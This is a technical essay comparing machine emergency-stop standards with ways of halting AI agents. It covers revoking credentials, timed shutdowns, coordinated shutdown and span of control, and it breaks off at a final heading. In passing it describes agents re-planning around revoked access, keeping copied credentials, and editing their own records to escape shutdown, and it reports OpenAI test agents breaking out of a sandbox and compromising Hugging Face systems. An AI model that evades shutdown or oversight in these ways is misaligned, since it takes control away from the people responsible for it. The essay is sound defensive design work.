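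Finally, the company can revoke the credentials. An administrator bars the agent's account from logging in to the database, ends its open sessions and cancels the key for the payment service. The script's next command fails. The model, the harness and the script may still be running, but none of them can change a balance or send a refund through those accounts. Refunds that the bank has already accepted still go out, and so do any that the agent scheduled on the payment service, unless somebody cancels them there.

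### Why authority is the nearest match

A category 0 stop removes whatever turns commands into motion, but it can leave the controller on. With safe torque off, for example, the robot's program can go on sending target positions while the motors produce no torque.

An agent's commands are tool calls, which take effect through the authority behind its credentials. That authority therefore plays the role of motor current in a machine. In the job above, if the company cuts only the link to the model, the script still converts all 10,000 balances and keeps paying the wrong people. Removing the authority alone prevents any further effect on the balances, however long the computation continues.

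Perez reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. He argues that a reliable stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. He distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which collapse its permissions or its access to tools. Both act on the system's authority, but he also counts enforcement in the computing hardware as a possible stop.

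The match has three weak points. The first is that a motor needs current constantly, whereas many services check authority only occasionally. A database typically checks a password when a connection opens, so a barred account can keep working through a session that is already open. Some services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer. If the token lasts 15 minutes, revoking the agent's account may have no effect for up to 15 minutes.

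An agent's authority can also be copied, whereas a motor receives current only through the cable its builder installed. Revoking one credential may leave the agent with others that it created. If an agent gets in through a security flaw, nobody granted it access, so there is no credential to revoke. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop the agents themselves.

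The last weakness is that an agent may try another way to reach its goal after losing access, whereas a robot controller with a dead drive won't switch to another motor. Lu describes how an agent whose first approach fails can plan again, try another tool, delegate, or find an unexpected route to its goal. To the agent, a revoked password looks much like any other failed attempt. Removing authority should come first because it ends the harm soonest, but the computation also has to end so that the agent can't keep trying.

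### The British advice on cutting the link

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting network access and communications with model infrastructure. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the centre as saying that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug".

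Cutting communications with the model stops the agent from making new decisions, and restricting the network prevents most outside effects. Each measure covers much of what the other misses, but neither stops work that an outside service has already accepted. In the balance conversion, nearly all the benefit would come from restricting the network, because the script needs no further decisions from the model.

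The advice treats credentials mainly as a way to limit damage in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that cover only the task and are short-lived where possible. Organisations should count keys, access grants and logged-in sessions towards the "blast radius" of an agent that goes wrong. These precautions also make the agent much easier to stop later. If it shares an administrator's account, revoking that account locks out the administrator too. A short-lived credential expires even if every other part of the stop fails.

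The NCSC also grades network restrictions on four levels, which the technology news site DIGIT describes as running from unrestricted access to no external network access with a locally hosted model. At the strictest level, the link to the model lies inside the organisation's own building, so blocking the internet connection wouldn't break it, and an operator would need a separate way to do so. Following the centre's advice to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service apart where possible would make that easier to build.

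### Category 0: removing the authority at once

The three categories can be applied to the balance conversion by treating the agent's authority as the equivalent of a machine's power. A category 0 stop revokes the database and payment credentials at once and ends the open sessions. A category 1 stop leaves some authority in place until the work has come to an orderly end, then removes it. A category 2 stop ends the work but leaves the authority in place.

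The table shows where each leaves the 10,000 balances. It assumes that a category 1 stop has a deadline of ten seconds.

| Stop | Balances in cents afterwards | Condition of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, each row committed separately | 6,200, possibly 6,201 | Boundary falls inside batch 13 |
| Category 0, one transaction per batch | 6,000 | Database has rolled back 200 rows |
| Category 1, batch rolled back | 6,000 | State recorded |
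| Category 1, batch finished | 6,500 | State recorded |
| Category 1, script ignores the request | 7,000 | Nothing recorded |
| Category 2, paused in mid-batch | 6,000, with 200 uncommitted | Locks and credentials still held |

Suppose first that the script commits every row as it goes. A category 0 stop then leaves 6,200 balances in cents and 3,800 in euros, or 6,201 and 3,799 if the database carried out a last change whose confirmation never reached the script. The script's log lists twelve finished batches, so an engineer who trusts the log and restarts at row 6,001 will convert 200 balances a second time. A customer with 45 euros, correctly stored as 4,500 cents, would then have 450,000 cents, or 4,500 euros. The engineer can't detect the error from the figures alone, since 4,500 could be a converted balance of 45 euros or an unconverted balance of 4,500 euros.

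If the script wraps each batch in a transaction, the database rolls back the unfinished batch when the session ends, so exactly 6,000 balances are in cents and the log is correct. Writing "batch 12 done" in the same transaction as the rows is more robust, because the database then keeps or discards the entry and the changes together.

It could also put all 10,000 rows into one transaction, and then a stop at any moment would return every balance to euros. But the script would keep each row it changed locked until the end of the run, for up to 100 seconds, and customers trying to spend from those balances would have to wait. PostgreSQL rolls back a transaction almost immediately, while MySQL has to undo the changes row by row, which can take longer than making them did.

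The refunds don't fit this scheme. While processing the 200 unfinished rows, the script sent two refunds and recorded them in the same transaction. The rollback erases those records but doesn't reverse the payments. The company then can't tell from its database whom to ask for the money back, and a restart would pay the same two people again.

The standard remedies are to commit a record of each refund before sending it and to attach a unique identifier that lets the payment service reject duplicates. Without them, an abrupt stop can roll back a transaction and leave no record of a refund that was already sent.

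Stopping at a clean boundary doesn't make the system safe either, because 4,000 customers still see a hundredth of their balance after the stop. The company can take the account pages offline without the agent or a script, just as the spring brake on a vertical axis works without current. Converting the balances before switching the website over would have been better still, because customers would have stayed on the old database during the conversion and an abrupt stop would not have affected them.

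### Category 1: an orderly end with a deadline

The employee's complaint is about the refunds, and no orderly end is worth another wrong payment. So the company shouldn't treat all the agent's authority alike. A category 1 stop might run in this order:

1. A stop program outside the harness cancels the payment key and every other credential that the cleanup doesn't need. It leaves the script able to write to the balance table and starts a ten-second clock.
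2. The script either finishes its batch or rolls it back, and starts no more.
3. The harness cancels scheduled jobs and background programs, and records the last finished batch and every refund sent.
4. The stop program revokes the remaining database access and ends the sessions, either when the harness reports that it has finished or when ten seconds have passed.

This combines a category 0 stop for payments with a category 1 stop for the table. Machine builders do something similar with the grinder, cutting power to the wheel at once but keeping the chuck energised.

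Finishing the batch takes another three seconds and converts 300 more balances. Rolling it back is faster and doesn't depend on the script working correctly, so it is the better default when the script may be faulty. But if the script recorded the two refunds only inside the open transaction, finishing the batch preserves that record. Ordinary code should make this choice by a fixed rule. If the harness left it to the model, each step of the cleanup would take seconds, and the component that caused the problem would have to stop it.

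Lu proposes a fuller version of the same procedure, called coordinated shutdown, for laboratories that test agents. The environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses. On a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Any task that would start when the agent falls silent must be disabled before the agent stops. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement takes over first. An independent verifier then checks for leftover processes, pending tasks and active permissions. Lu reports no trial of the design. Its weakness is that, if the record is incomplete, the controller has trouble stopping only the affected work and may interrupt unrelated tasks.

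The deadline matters if the script ignores the request to stop. The script then continues at 100 rows a second until the stop program cuts it off after ten seconds. By then it has finished batches 13 and 14 and is partway through batch 15, so 7,000 balances end up in cents, 1,000 more than after a category 0 stop. A failed category 1 stop made the carriage travel farther along its rail for the same reason.

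Batch size limits how short the deadline can be. A batch of 500 takes five seconds, so a ten-second deadline leaves time to finish one and write the record. A batch of 50,000 would take more than eight minutes, so any reasonable deadline would cut it off. Smaller batches allow quicker stops but require more commits.

Operating systems have long ended programs in this way. On Unix-like systems, an administrator first sends a termination signal, SIGTERM, which a program can catch to save its work and close its files. If the program is still running after a grace period, a second signal, SIGKILL, ends it, and no program can catch or ignore SIGKILL. By default, the container tool Docker waits 10 seconds between the two signals, the cluster manager Kubernetes waits 30, and the Linux service manager systemd waits 90.

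The sequence closely resembles SS1-t, the timed version of a category 1 stop in a drive, except that SIGKILL ends a process instead of removing power. If the employee kills only the script, the agent still has the harness, the model and both credentials, and can start the script again. Existing tools therefore provide the right timing for a category 1 stop of an agent, but the company has to make the cutoff revoke the credentials as well as end the process.

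Grace periods also lack the monitoring of SS1-r, which checks during the stop that the axis is slowing. The conversion could have a similar check. Once the stop begins, the only legitimate commands are those that end the current batch and write the record. If the script begins batch 14 or the agent calls any other tool, the stop program can revoke everything immediately. In the failed case above, it would act after three seconds rather than ten and leave 6,500 balances in cents instead of 7,000.

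### Category 2: a pause

A harness often pauses while it waits for a person to approve an action or answer a question. During the pause, the model produces nothing and no tool runs, but the credentials remain valid. This is a controlled stop with authority left available. It works for a five-minute wait, just as keeping a drive powered works for a machinist who wants to move an axis slightly.

Pausing the script in the middle of a batch works badly because the transaction stays open and the 200 changed rows stay locked, so a customer in that group who tries to make a purchase has to wait. By default, MySQL times out after 50 seconds and returns an error, while PostgreSQL waits for as long as the lock lasts. A pause between batches holds no locks, and would leave 6,500 balances in cents if the script finished batch 13 first.

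Long pauses can leave an agent with outdated information, which is a less obvious problem. The model relies on the text of past tool results, and an engineer may correct some balances in the database by hand while the agent waits. A robot arm that holds its position for an hour resumes from its actual position, but an agent resumes with the old balances unless the harness makes it read the database again.

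Category 2 is unsuitable for stopping a software agent in an emergency, for much the same reason as on a machine. The stop lasts only as long as the harness keeps the agent's loop suspended, and a bug, a restart or a mistaken click can resume the agent with all its permissions. A drive in safe operating stop has a monitor that cuts the torque if the axis moves more than a set distance, perhaps a few millimetres. A monitor on a paused agent could revoke its credentials after the first unexpected tool call, but if that call was a payment or a deletion, the harm would already be done.

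### A stopping distance without friction

The carriage's stopping distance could be calculated because friction slows it by a known amount every second. Sent payments and scheduled jobs don't slow down, so a 40-euro refund that the agent has scheduled for midnight goes out in full at midnight, however long ago the agent stopped. Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, which operators have to do in sequence, because a clean stop must close the scheduled tasks and sent instructions that a halted agent leaves behind one by one.

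The company can still calculate the largest number of refunds that could go out after the employee gives the order to stop. This number is N = r × T + Q, where r is the highest rate at which the payment service accepts refunds, T is the time until it rejects the agent's key, and Q is the number of refunds already scheduled. If the service accepts one refund a second and rejects the key after ten seconds, and 25 refunds are already scheduled, N is 35, or 1,400 euros. If the service instead accepts a 15-minute token until it expires, T becomes 900 seconds and N becomes 925, or 37,000 euros. Cancelling the scheduled refunds reduces Q to zero, but this requires a complete list of them.

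The formula has the same form as the one for placing a light curtain, and it also needs firm upper limits. Walking people and motors have top speeds, but no law of physics limits how fast an agent can send refunds. There is a maximum rate r only if the payment service enforces one, and the amount per refund is bounded only if the service caps it. Limits written into the agent's instructions aren't firm enough to use in the formula.

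Counting also works only for harms that add up. The old database is still there, and the agent could delete it with a single command during the ten seconds of an otherwise orderly stop. No deadline is short enough to rule that out. The company has to withhold permission to delete it from the agent until a person has checked the new copy.

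## What an emergency stop must do

Stop categories describe what happens to a machine's power. ISO 13850 covers the rest of an emergency stop, including who can start it, what it overrides and how it ends. The standard defines an emergency stop as a function that is started by a single human action and is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machine or damage to work in progress. A worker may therefore press the red button to save a casting even if nobody is in danger.

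In ISO's definition, an emergency can arise from a fault or during normal operation, for instance because of something a person does. If a conveyor belt catches somebody's sleeve while running as its builder intended, the control system has no error to detect, so a person has to see the danger and act.

### Starting the stop

One press, pull or kick must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. Unlocking a screen, opening a menu and confirming would take seconds, and frightened people skip steps. The machine must then finish stopping "without any further intervention", so nobody has to keep holding the button or go and close a valve.

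The emergency stop function "shall be available and operational at all times", whatever mode the machine is in. People tend to be closest to a machine in unusual modes, such as cleaning, setup or programming. A programmer working inside a robot cell's fence needs the arm to move, so the gate switch can't be used to keep it still, and the emergency stop is one of the few protections left.

Availability also depends on testing. A button that nobody has pressed for a year may have failed months ago. In the first edition of the standard, from 1996, ISO asked builders to consider periodic tests for rarely used devices. Suppose a stop circuit fails silently about once in 100 years. With yearly tests, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the circuit is dead at a random moment is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. Monthly tests cut this to about 1 in 2,400.

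### Overriding other functions

An emergency stop takes priority over every other function and operation of the machine, but it must not impair other kinds of protection. ISO's examples are the release of trapped people and fire suppression. If a hydraulic press has closed on somebody's hand, an emergency stop that froze the press and blocked the release valve would keep the hand trapped, so the builder must make sure rescuers can open the press while the stop is in force.

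ISO also lets builders add other actions to the stop, such as reversing a movement, although the standard doesn't cover their design. For example, a pair of feed rollers might move apart after stopping so that a caught arm comes free.

### Staying stopped

The stop has to last until a person resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may affect the stopped operations, because the person at the start button often can't see someone inside the machine and may not know why it stopped.

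Resetting an emergency stop does not restart the machine. Releasing the button, usually by twisting or pulling it, only permits a restart, which requires a separate start command. Otherwise a bystander who idly twisted the button could set the machine moving while a mechanic was inside the fence.

Under the 1996 edition, a person could reset an emergency stop device only by acting on that device, and the machine couldn't restart until people had reset every pressed device. Requiring every reset matters when two workers press different buttons for different reasons, because the person who releases one may not know about the other. Resetting at the device also brings somebody back to where the trouble was. Under the current edition, the machine's instructions must include an inspection before the reset, according to a summary on the page where the standards seller iTeh offers ISO's text.

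### Pressing without weighing the consequences

The stop must not create additional hazards, so a grinder's magnetic chuck stays energised. Under clause 4.1.1.6, builders must also design the function so that the decision to press "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects".

The person at the button has perhaps a second to act and sees only part of the machine. If pressing it could hurt someone else, the operator would have to compare two injuries on the spot. Many people would hesitate, and hesitation delays the stop just as a slow brake does. The designer, who has months and all the drawings, therefore has to make that comparison in advance.

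The clause is hard for a walking humanoid robot to meet. If an abrupt stop might topple the robot onto a bystander, anyone who saw it walking towards a colleague would have to guess whether stopping it was more dangerous than letting it continue. The robot meets the clause only if it can halt and stay standing so reliably that nobody needs to consider the risk of a fall before stopping it.

The clause is too strict if read literally, because some stops will always cause losses, such as a ruined sheet of steel or an hour's lost production. A workable reading is that pressing must never be a worse choice than not pressing in any emergency the designer can foresee. Even then, a worker who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will weigh the effects before pressing. No circuit can prevent that, so managers have to accept mistaken presses.

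### Why it cannot replace a safeguard

In the 1996 edition, ISO recommended designing the emergency stop as a backup for when something else fails. To illustrate the difference between a backup and a sole protection, suppose workers reach into a machine 1,000 times a year, and somebody presses the button in time on half of the occasions when a hand is in danger.

- With only the button, 500 reaches a year end with a hand in the moving parts.
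- With a light curtain that fails once in 100,000 reaches, this happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century.
- With the curtain and the button, it happens once in two centuries.

The button halves the number of accidents in both cases, but the curtain accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Half is a generous estimate, because rollers can draw in a hand faster than anyone can react.

The standard's exemption for hand-held machines makes sense, because a person using a drill can already stop it by letting go of the trigger. For other machines, European law separately requires an emergency stop. According to the preface to the European edition of the ISO standard, CEN adopted the text unchanged to give manufacturers a way to meet requirement 1.2.4.3 of the Machinery Directive.

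### Four functions that people confuse with it

| Function | What triggers it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | The operator or the program | Ending a cycle or a shift |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a gate switch | Keeping people away from moving parts |
| Emergency stop | A person | Ending a hazard that has appeared |
| Emergency switching off | A person | Ending an electrical hazard, such as a shock |
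| Isolation | A worker with a lock | Keeping energy out during maintenance |

A normal stop can be any of the three categories. It needs no latch, because no one has reported a danger, and the next start command ends it. A protective stop doesn't require anyone to notice a danger, and on some machines it resets automatically when the person leaves the light curtain. An automatic reset would be unacceptable after an emergency stop, because the machine can't detect whether whatever made someone press the button has gone away.

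Emergency switching off cuts the electrical supply to all or part of an installation. In German, this is *Not-Aus* and the emergency stop is *Not-Halt*, though many people use *Not-Aus* for both. The distinction matters on a modern drive, where an emergency stop through safe torque off does not protect an electrician who is touching a live terminal. Switching off the supply would, but it might also release a workpiece from its chuck.

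Isolation happens before anyone is in danger. A mechanic opens a main switch, locks it with a padlock, keeps the only key, releases stored energy such as compressed air or a raised load, and checks that nothing moves. An emergency stop button can't isolate a machine, because anyone can release it and somebody else can then press start. It also leaves air in the cylinders. ISO states in a note that an emergency stop is not a way to prevent unexpected start-up, and under OSHA's lockout rule, push buttons are not energy-isolating devices.

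### The design of the button

The familiar emergency stop is a red mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background. The 1996 edition required the red head and, as far as practicable, the yellow background. The head is wide enough to hit with a palm, an elbow or a gloved hand. The colours are for people unfamiliar with the machine, since ISO wanted the device to be easy for "the operator and others who may need to operate it". ISO also allowed ropes, bars and handles, and in some applications foot pedals without a protective cover.

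The button usually works by breaking a circuit. The machine runs only while current flows through closed contacts, so it stops when someone presses the button and opens them, or when a wire breaks. Contacts can weld together after a surge, and a spring may be too weak to separate them. The standard therefore requires positive opening, in which pressing the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts.

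A mechanical latch then holds the head down. ISO ruled out a device that could latch without sending the stop command, because such a button would look pressed while the machine kept running. If part of the device fails, the stop command has priority over the latch, so a button with a broken latch should still stop the machine.

Along a conveyor, a pull rope can replace a row of buttons. Designers must consider how far and how hard a person has to pull it and whether anything nearby gets in the way. If the rope breaks or comes off its hook, the machine must stop automatically, although the 1996 edition allowed other measures in exceptional places such as open-cast mines. The person resetting it should be able to see the whole rope from the reset point. If they can't, they should walk its length first to find out why somebody pulled it.

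A button at hip height beside a gangway gets many accidental presses. A shroud, which is a raised collar around the button's head, keeps out hips and trolleys. A high collar can also block a palm or a thick glove, so a panicking person may have to aim with a finger. ISO noted in 1996 that measures against accidental operation shouldn't impair access. Moving the button away from the gangway is often better, as long as people can still reach it without passing the hazard.

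### Portable and wireless stations

A robot programmer carries a pendant, a handheld control panel with its own emergency stop, and may later unplug it and leave it on a bench. The button is still red on yellow, but it no longer works. Somebody who hits it in a panic loses seconds before realising that the machine is still moving. The 1996 edition already included a warning about confusion between active and inactive devices, both for pendants and for machinery that workers can partly isolate.

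Builders can keep people from mistaking a disconnected pendant's emergency stop for a working one in several ways. The head of the button can be a neutral colour that glows red only while the button is active, or a cover can slide over it when the pendant disconnects. A cheaper option is to store idle pendants in a closed cabinet, but this works only if people put them there. The machine also needs at least one fixed emergency stop button that works whether or not a pendant is present.

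A press on a wireless emergency stop station has to travel over a radio link that may be down. If the machine kept running after losing the signal, its emergency stop would not be available at all times, so it must make an emergency stop when it has received no signal for a set time. A short time limit causes needless stops whenever a battery runs low or a forklift blocks the signal, while a long one adds to the stopping distance. At the humanoid cell's limit of 192 milliseconds, a carriage moving at 1.5 m/s would cover 29 cm before it began to brake.

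Resetting is also riskier without a cable, because the person holding the station may release the button from another room, where they can't see the machine. The current edition of the ISO standard has a separate clause on this. One solution is to also require someone to operate a second reset control fixed beside the machine.

### The escalator at Davis station

Around five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man lost his balance at the foot of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the escalator and tightened around his throat. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on surveillance video obtained by NBC Boston and on Boston Globe reporting, more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes. Two tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the emergency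 stop. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, when the man no longer had a pulse. He died ten days later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026).

Elevator World reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes and that this brought the staff, but Infobae reports that nobody had yet contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived.

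American escalators follow their own safety code instead of ISO 13850, but their stop buttons work on the same principle. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, as saying that anyone can press the red "STOP" button at the top and bottom of each escalator. By that account, a button was close to where the man lay, and one press by any of the people who passed would have stopped the escalator, which the employee did at 5:21.

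As the death shows, the single-action requirement shortens only what happens after someone realises that the machine must be stopped. The 1996 edition of the ISO standard illustrated an emergency stop with a timeline that begins at that point, before the press, when "a person becomes aware of the necessity" of stopping. Each passer-by first had to notice the man, recognise that the moving steps were strangling him, know that a button existed and feel entitled to use it. The video can't show which of these failed. Some people may have thought he was drunk or asleep, and others may have assumed that staff were on their way.

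Later entrapments on Boston's subway went better. In June, an escalator caught somebody's loose clothing, passers-by pressed the button, and fire crews freed the person unhurt (City of Cambridge, *Escalator Safety*, 2026). On 31 July, the Davis escalator caught a woman's clothing and another rider pressed the button (Elevator World, 2026). She hurt her hand and, according to Axios (2026), went to hospital. By then, the MBTA had publicised the buttons, and the video of the February death had been in the news since May.

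Three cases can't establish that the publicity was responsible. According to WHDH (2026), the rider who pressed the button in July was directly ahead of the woman at the bottom of the escalator, so that rider may have seen her fall and had the button within reach. The people in February came upon a man already lying there.

The Cambridge fire department advises riders to "preplan", meaning to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator. This is sensible advice, but it puts part of the burden on the public, and few people walking through a station plan ahead. To show which machinery a button stops, ISO prefers pictograms and obvious placement to text or prior knowledge.

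A stronger response is to stop relying on passers-by. No automatic device had stopped the steps before the employee did, so the button was the only protection left, which ISO's rule about complementary measures is meant to prevent. Sensors that detect a fallen rider would help, and so would staff who can watch the escalators. The MBTA's general manager told NBC Boston that the inspector on duty had started at 4:45 and was working through the opening checklist. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant, told NBC Boston that the authority had failed in its duty of care. Cambridge Day reports that the state's corrective order instead concerns the tracking and reporting of injuries that later prove fatal, after the MBTA failed to report this death.

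### When a needless stop can injure

Someone who does press the button may be wrong, and stopping a full escalator abruptly can throw riders off balance. An escalator moving at 0.5 m/s on a 30-degree slope carries its riders forward at about 0.43 m/s, and their bodies would keep moving if the steps stopped instantly. A rider can stay upright by placing a foot a distance v√(h/g) ahead, where v is the forward speed, h the height of the body's centre of mass (about 1 m) and g the acceleration of gravity. This comes to roughly 14 cm. The toes reach only about 10 cm ahead of the point where a standing person's weight rests, so a rider who isn't holding the handrail has to take a step. On a down escalator, that step is onto a lower stair, where someone may be standing.

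If the steps slow evenly over 20 cm, the shortest distance that the European escalator standard, EN 115-1, allows at this speed, the forward deceleration is 0.54 m/s². A rider pressing down with the toes can resist up to about g × 0.1/1, or 0.98 m/s², so most people can stay where they are. A frail person or someone carrying luggage could still fall.

With the gentler stop, the comb at the bottom may draw in up to another 20 cm of a trapped scarf, so the designer has to choose between the trapped rider and the others before anyone needs the button. If nearly all riders can withstand the stop, a mistaken press gives them a jolt and a walk down the stairs, while failing to press when someone is trapped can kill. A passer-by who is unsure should therefore press, and clause 4.1.1.6 is meant to put people in that position.

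### The same requirements for the migration agent

The employee who saw refunds going to the wrong customers could not stop everything with one action, because the database access, the payment key and the scheduled refunds were probably in three different systems. One command that dealt with all three in a fixed order would meet the first requirement, provided the employee was allowed to use it without asking an administrator.

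The chat window used to instruct an agent may already have a stop button, but it can have the same problem as the unplugged pendant. In some harnesses the button ends only the model's current reply, so everything appears to have stopped while a script the agent started is still running. The button should either stop the script too or be labeled as stopping only the reply.

Software is harder to keep stopped than a motor, because service managers routinely restart programs that have ended. A latch for the agent would be a record, outside the harness, that blocks new sessions and new credentials until a person clears it. Clearing it should permit a restart but not trigger one. Many job queues hand unfinished work to a program as soon as it reconnects, so restoring the agent's access could let it send the next refund before anyone had found the mistake. The company would have to pause the queue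 separately and keep it paused until someone deliberately restarts it.

Whether the employee can press the stop without thinking depends on how the script's author chose to commit changes. If the script commits row by row, an employee who knows this has good reason to hesitate. If it commits each batch together with its log entry, a mistaken stop causes little more than a rerun and a short outage of the account pages.

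## How much one stop button stops

A factory may have dozens of emergency stop buttons, and whoever presses one needs to know which machines it will stop. Each button has a span of control, which ISO defines as a "predetermined section of the machinery under control of specific emergency stop device(s)". The builder sets that section during design, so nobody has to choose it in an emergency.

By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. ISO 13850 allows an exception where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily. A button's span of control can then be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and the spans of different buttons can overlap.

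On a production line, it isn't obvious what "the whole machine" is. The 2024 draft revision of ISO 11161, the standard on linking machines into a system, treats such a system as "a whole new and different machine". ANSI B11.20, the American counterpart, does too. According to Control Engineering's *Exploring the updated safety standard for integrated manufacturing systems*, written by the chair of the responsible subcommittee, linking machines typically adds hazards that none of their makers foresaw.

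Combined with the default, this would make every button on a line stop the entire line, so builders of long lines rely heavily on the exception.

### Choosing the section

ISO 13850 lists five things for the designer to consider:

- the layout, based on the area people can see
- whether people can recognise a hazard, for instance by sight, noise or smell
- safety implications for the production process
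- people's foreseeable exposure to hazards
- possible hazards next to the section

In practice, whether one button should stop a given machine on the line depends largely on whether it would be dangerous for that machine to keep running after somebody pressed the button, and whether it would be dangerous for it to stop.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires that stop controls can also stop related equipment "if its continued operation may be dangerous". ISO requires that pressing a button not create a hazard in any span of control, meaning the set of machines a button stops. A button's span should therefore include machines that are dangerous only if they keep running and exclude those that are dangerous only if they stop. A machine that is dangerous either way needs a planned shutdown sequence instead of a plain stop.

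Somebody who sees a machine 10 metres away dragging in a colleague will hit the nearest button and expect that machine to stop. *E-Stop*, a guide from the German sensor maker Leuze, therefore recommends that the span of control include, where appropriate, the entire area visible from the button.

Leuze also reports that nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to reach a stop button on a packaging machine, and that a draft standard for conveyors allows up to 40 metres between buttons on straight lines longer than 80 metres. Closely spaced buttons are quicker to reach, but a frightened person is also more likely to press the wrong one if the buttons don't all stop the same equipment.

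### The robot cell on a foundry line

Suppose the robot cell belongs to a foundry. A pouring line fills moulds with molten iron, the castings cool on a 40-metre roller conveyor, and a belt carries them through the gap in the fence to the robot. The belt runs at 0.25 m/s. The castings are 30 cm long and travel a metre apart, so one reaches the robot every four seconds. These numbers are illustrative.

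If the button at the gate stopped only the robot, the belt would keep delivering castings, which would queue at its end. After about 17 seconds, the seventh would stop in the fence gap, 2 metres from the end of the belt. With the belt still pushing, a casting could ride up over the one in front and fall on somebody who had come to help. The button would also do nothing for a person whose sleeve was caught in the belt.

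Stopping the whole foundry would create a different hazard. If the ladle's tilting motor stopped in the middle of a pour, the ladle would stay tilted and the iron would overflow the mould.

It would be better for the gate button to stop only the robot and the cell's belt. The cooling conveyor can keep running for a while because its rollers let castings queue. It normally carries 40 castings and has room for 133, so it can take 93 more, which arrive over just more than six minutes. Meanwhile, an ordinary control signal makes the pouring line empty its ladle and stop. If that signal fails, the queue eventually reaches the pouring line, so the builder also needs a sensor that detects a full conveyor and starts the same shutdown.

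The complete line might have these spans:

| Button | Robot | Cell belt | Cooling conveyor | Pouring line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the gate | stops | stops | runs | runs |
| At the fence gap | stops | stops | stops | runs |
| At the pouring station | runs | runs | stops | ladle tilts back, then stops |

The button at the fence gap covers the cooling conveyor because a hand could get caught where the rollers meet the belt. The pouring station's button covers it too. If workers press both buttons, the conveyor stays still until they release both.

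Engineers program something very similar to this table. In Leuze's description, each machine's controller reports the state of its buttons to a central safety controller, which passes the stop on to every machine in the span. The central controller must still accept new presses during a stop, because under ISO 13850 a press in one span must not prevent an emergency stop in another.

Dividing the line also makes everyday work easier. According to Control Engineering, the main benefit is that workers can safely enter one part of a system while other parts keep producing. Minimal downtime and a prompt restart also reduce people's motivation to defeat the safeguards, according to ISO's draft.

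### Telling people what a button stops

*ISO13850*, a page by the Japanese switch maker IDEC, quotes the conditions for having more than one span of control, meaning the part of the machinery that a given stop button covers. People must be able to identify a button's span at the button itself and readily associate the button with the hazard. The machine's instructions must also describe the spans.

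According to IDEC, the red head and its yellow background should carry no text or symbols, because reading them takes time. Any marking that shows what the button stops therefore has to go beside it. ISO suggests a pictogram, but Leuze complains that the standard doesn't clearly define its design. A plan of the line with the stopped section shaded would be reasonable, but few people will study a plan during an accident, so they will have to rely mainly on the button's position. Most people will expect a button on the fence to stop whatever is behind the fence.

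A remote control's position does not show which machine it controls. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires each remote control unit for mobile machinery to clearly identify the machinery it controls, and the signal may affect only that machinery. A software agent's stop button has the same problem, since it is usually on a screen far from the computers that do the work.

### The section that an agent builds

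Unlike a conveyor, an agent can add to the work that a stop has to cover. By the time the employee at the migrating company wants to stop the refunds, the agent may have scheduled more refunds for midnight and started a second agent to check the amounts. It may also have changed the unit for amounts to cents in a shared settings file.

An invoicing program reads that file every hour, but its records are still in euros. The next time it reads the file, it will treat 45 euros as 45 cents and bill customers a hundredth of what they owe. The program is not an agent and has run for years, so nobody would think to list it among the agent's work.

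| What the agent leaves behind | Who can stop it | Where the company can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent | The company | The harness's log |
| Refunds scheduled for midnight | The payment service, at the company's request | The service's list of scheduled payments |
| The changed settings file | The owner of each program that reads it | Often nowhere, since most systems don't log who reads a file |
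| Refunds the bank has accepted | Nobody at the company | The bank statement |

The company could interrupt the agent at different places, such as its network or its credentials, but each would affect only some of these rows.

### Coordinated shutdown

In Lu's coordinated shutdown, the controller works out the span only when the stop begins, from the records of what each agent has started. Agents must not be able to change the records or the controls, since an agent that could edit its record could remove work from the span.

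The design also covers effects like the edited settings file. Lu points out that saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations can influence other agents and programs after the original run has ended. The shutdown has to disable any of these that could restart the work, and it may also have to stop anything another program has already used them to start. In a test laboratory, the span also includes agents that only help to run the test.

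The harness carries out most launches, so recording them is fairly easy, but the record needs to be nearly perfect. If an agent makes 50 launches and each has a 99% chance of being recorded, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be missing. Unrecorded work may keep running after a stop.

Tracing shared files is much harder. Suppose five programs read the changed settings, each passes its results to five more, and each of those to another five. After three steps, 155 programs have received data that depends on the agent's edit. Stopping all of them might do more damage than the wrong invoices, so the company would probably correct the file and check the results instead. Lu's procedure is therefore more convincing for work that an agent started than for the indirect effects of something it wrote.

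Lu warns that even a successful check by the independent verifier confirms only the conditions it tested. Restarting requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the evaluators plan to reuse. This resembles ISO's requirement to inspect a machine before resetting its emergency stop.

Lu says the procedure can stop only activity that the evaluators still control. If an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutdown may not be able to undo it. Lu therefore puts the test inside an outer containment boundary. As long as that boundary holds, it limits how far the span can grow.

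### Who could stop what at Hugging Face

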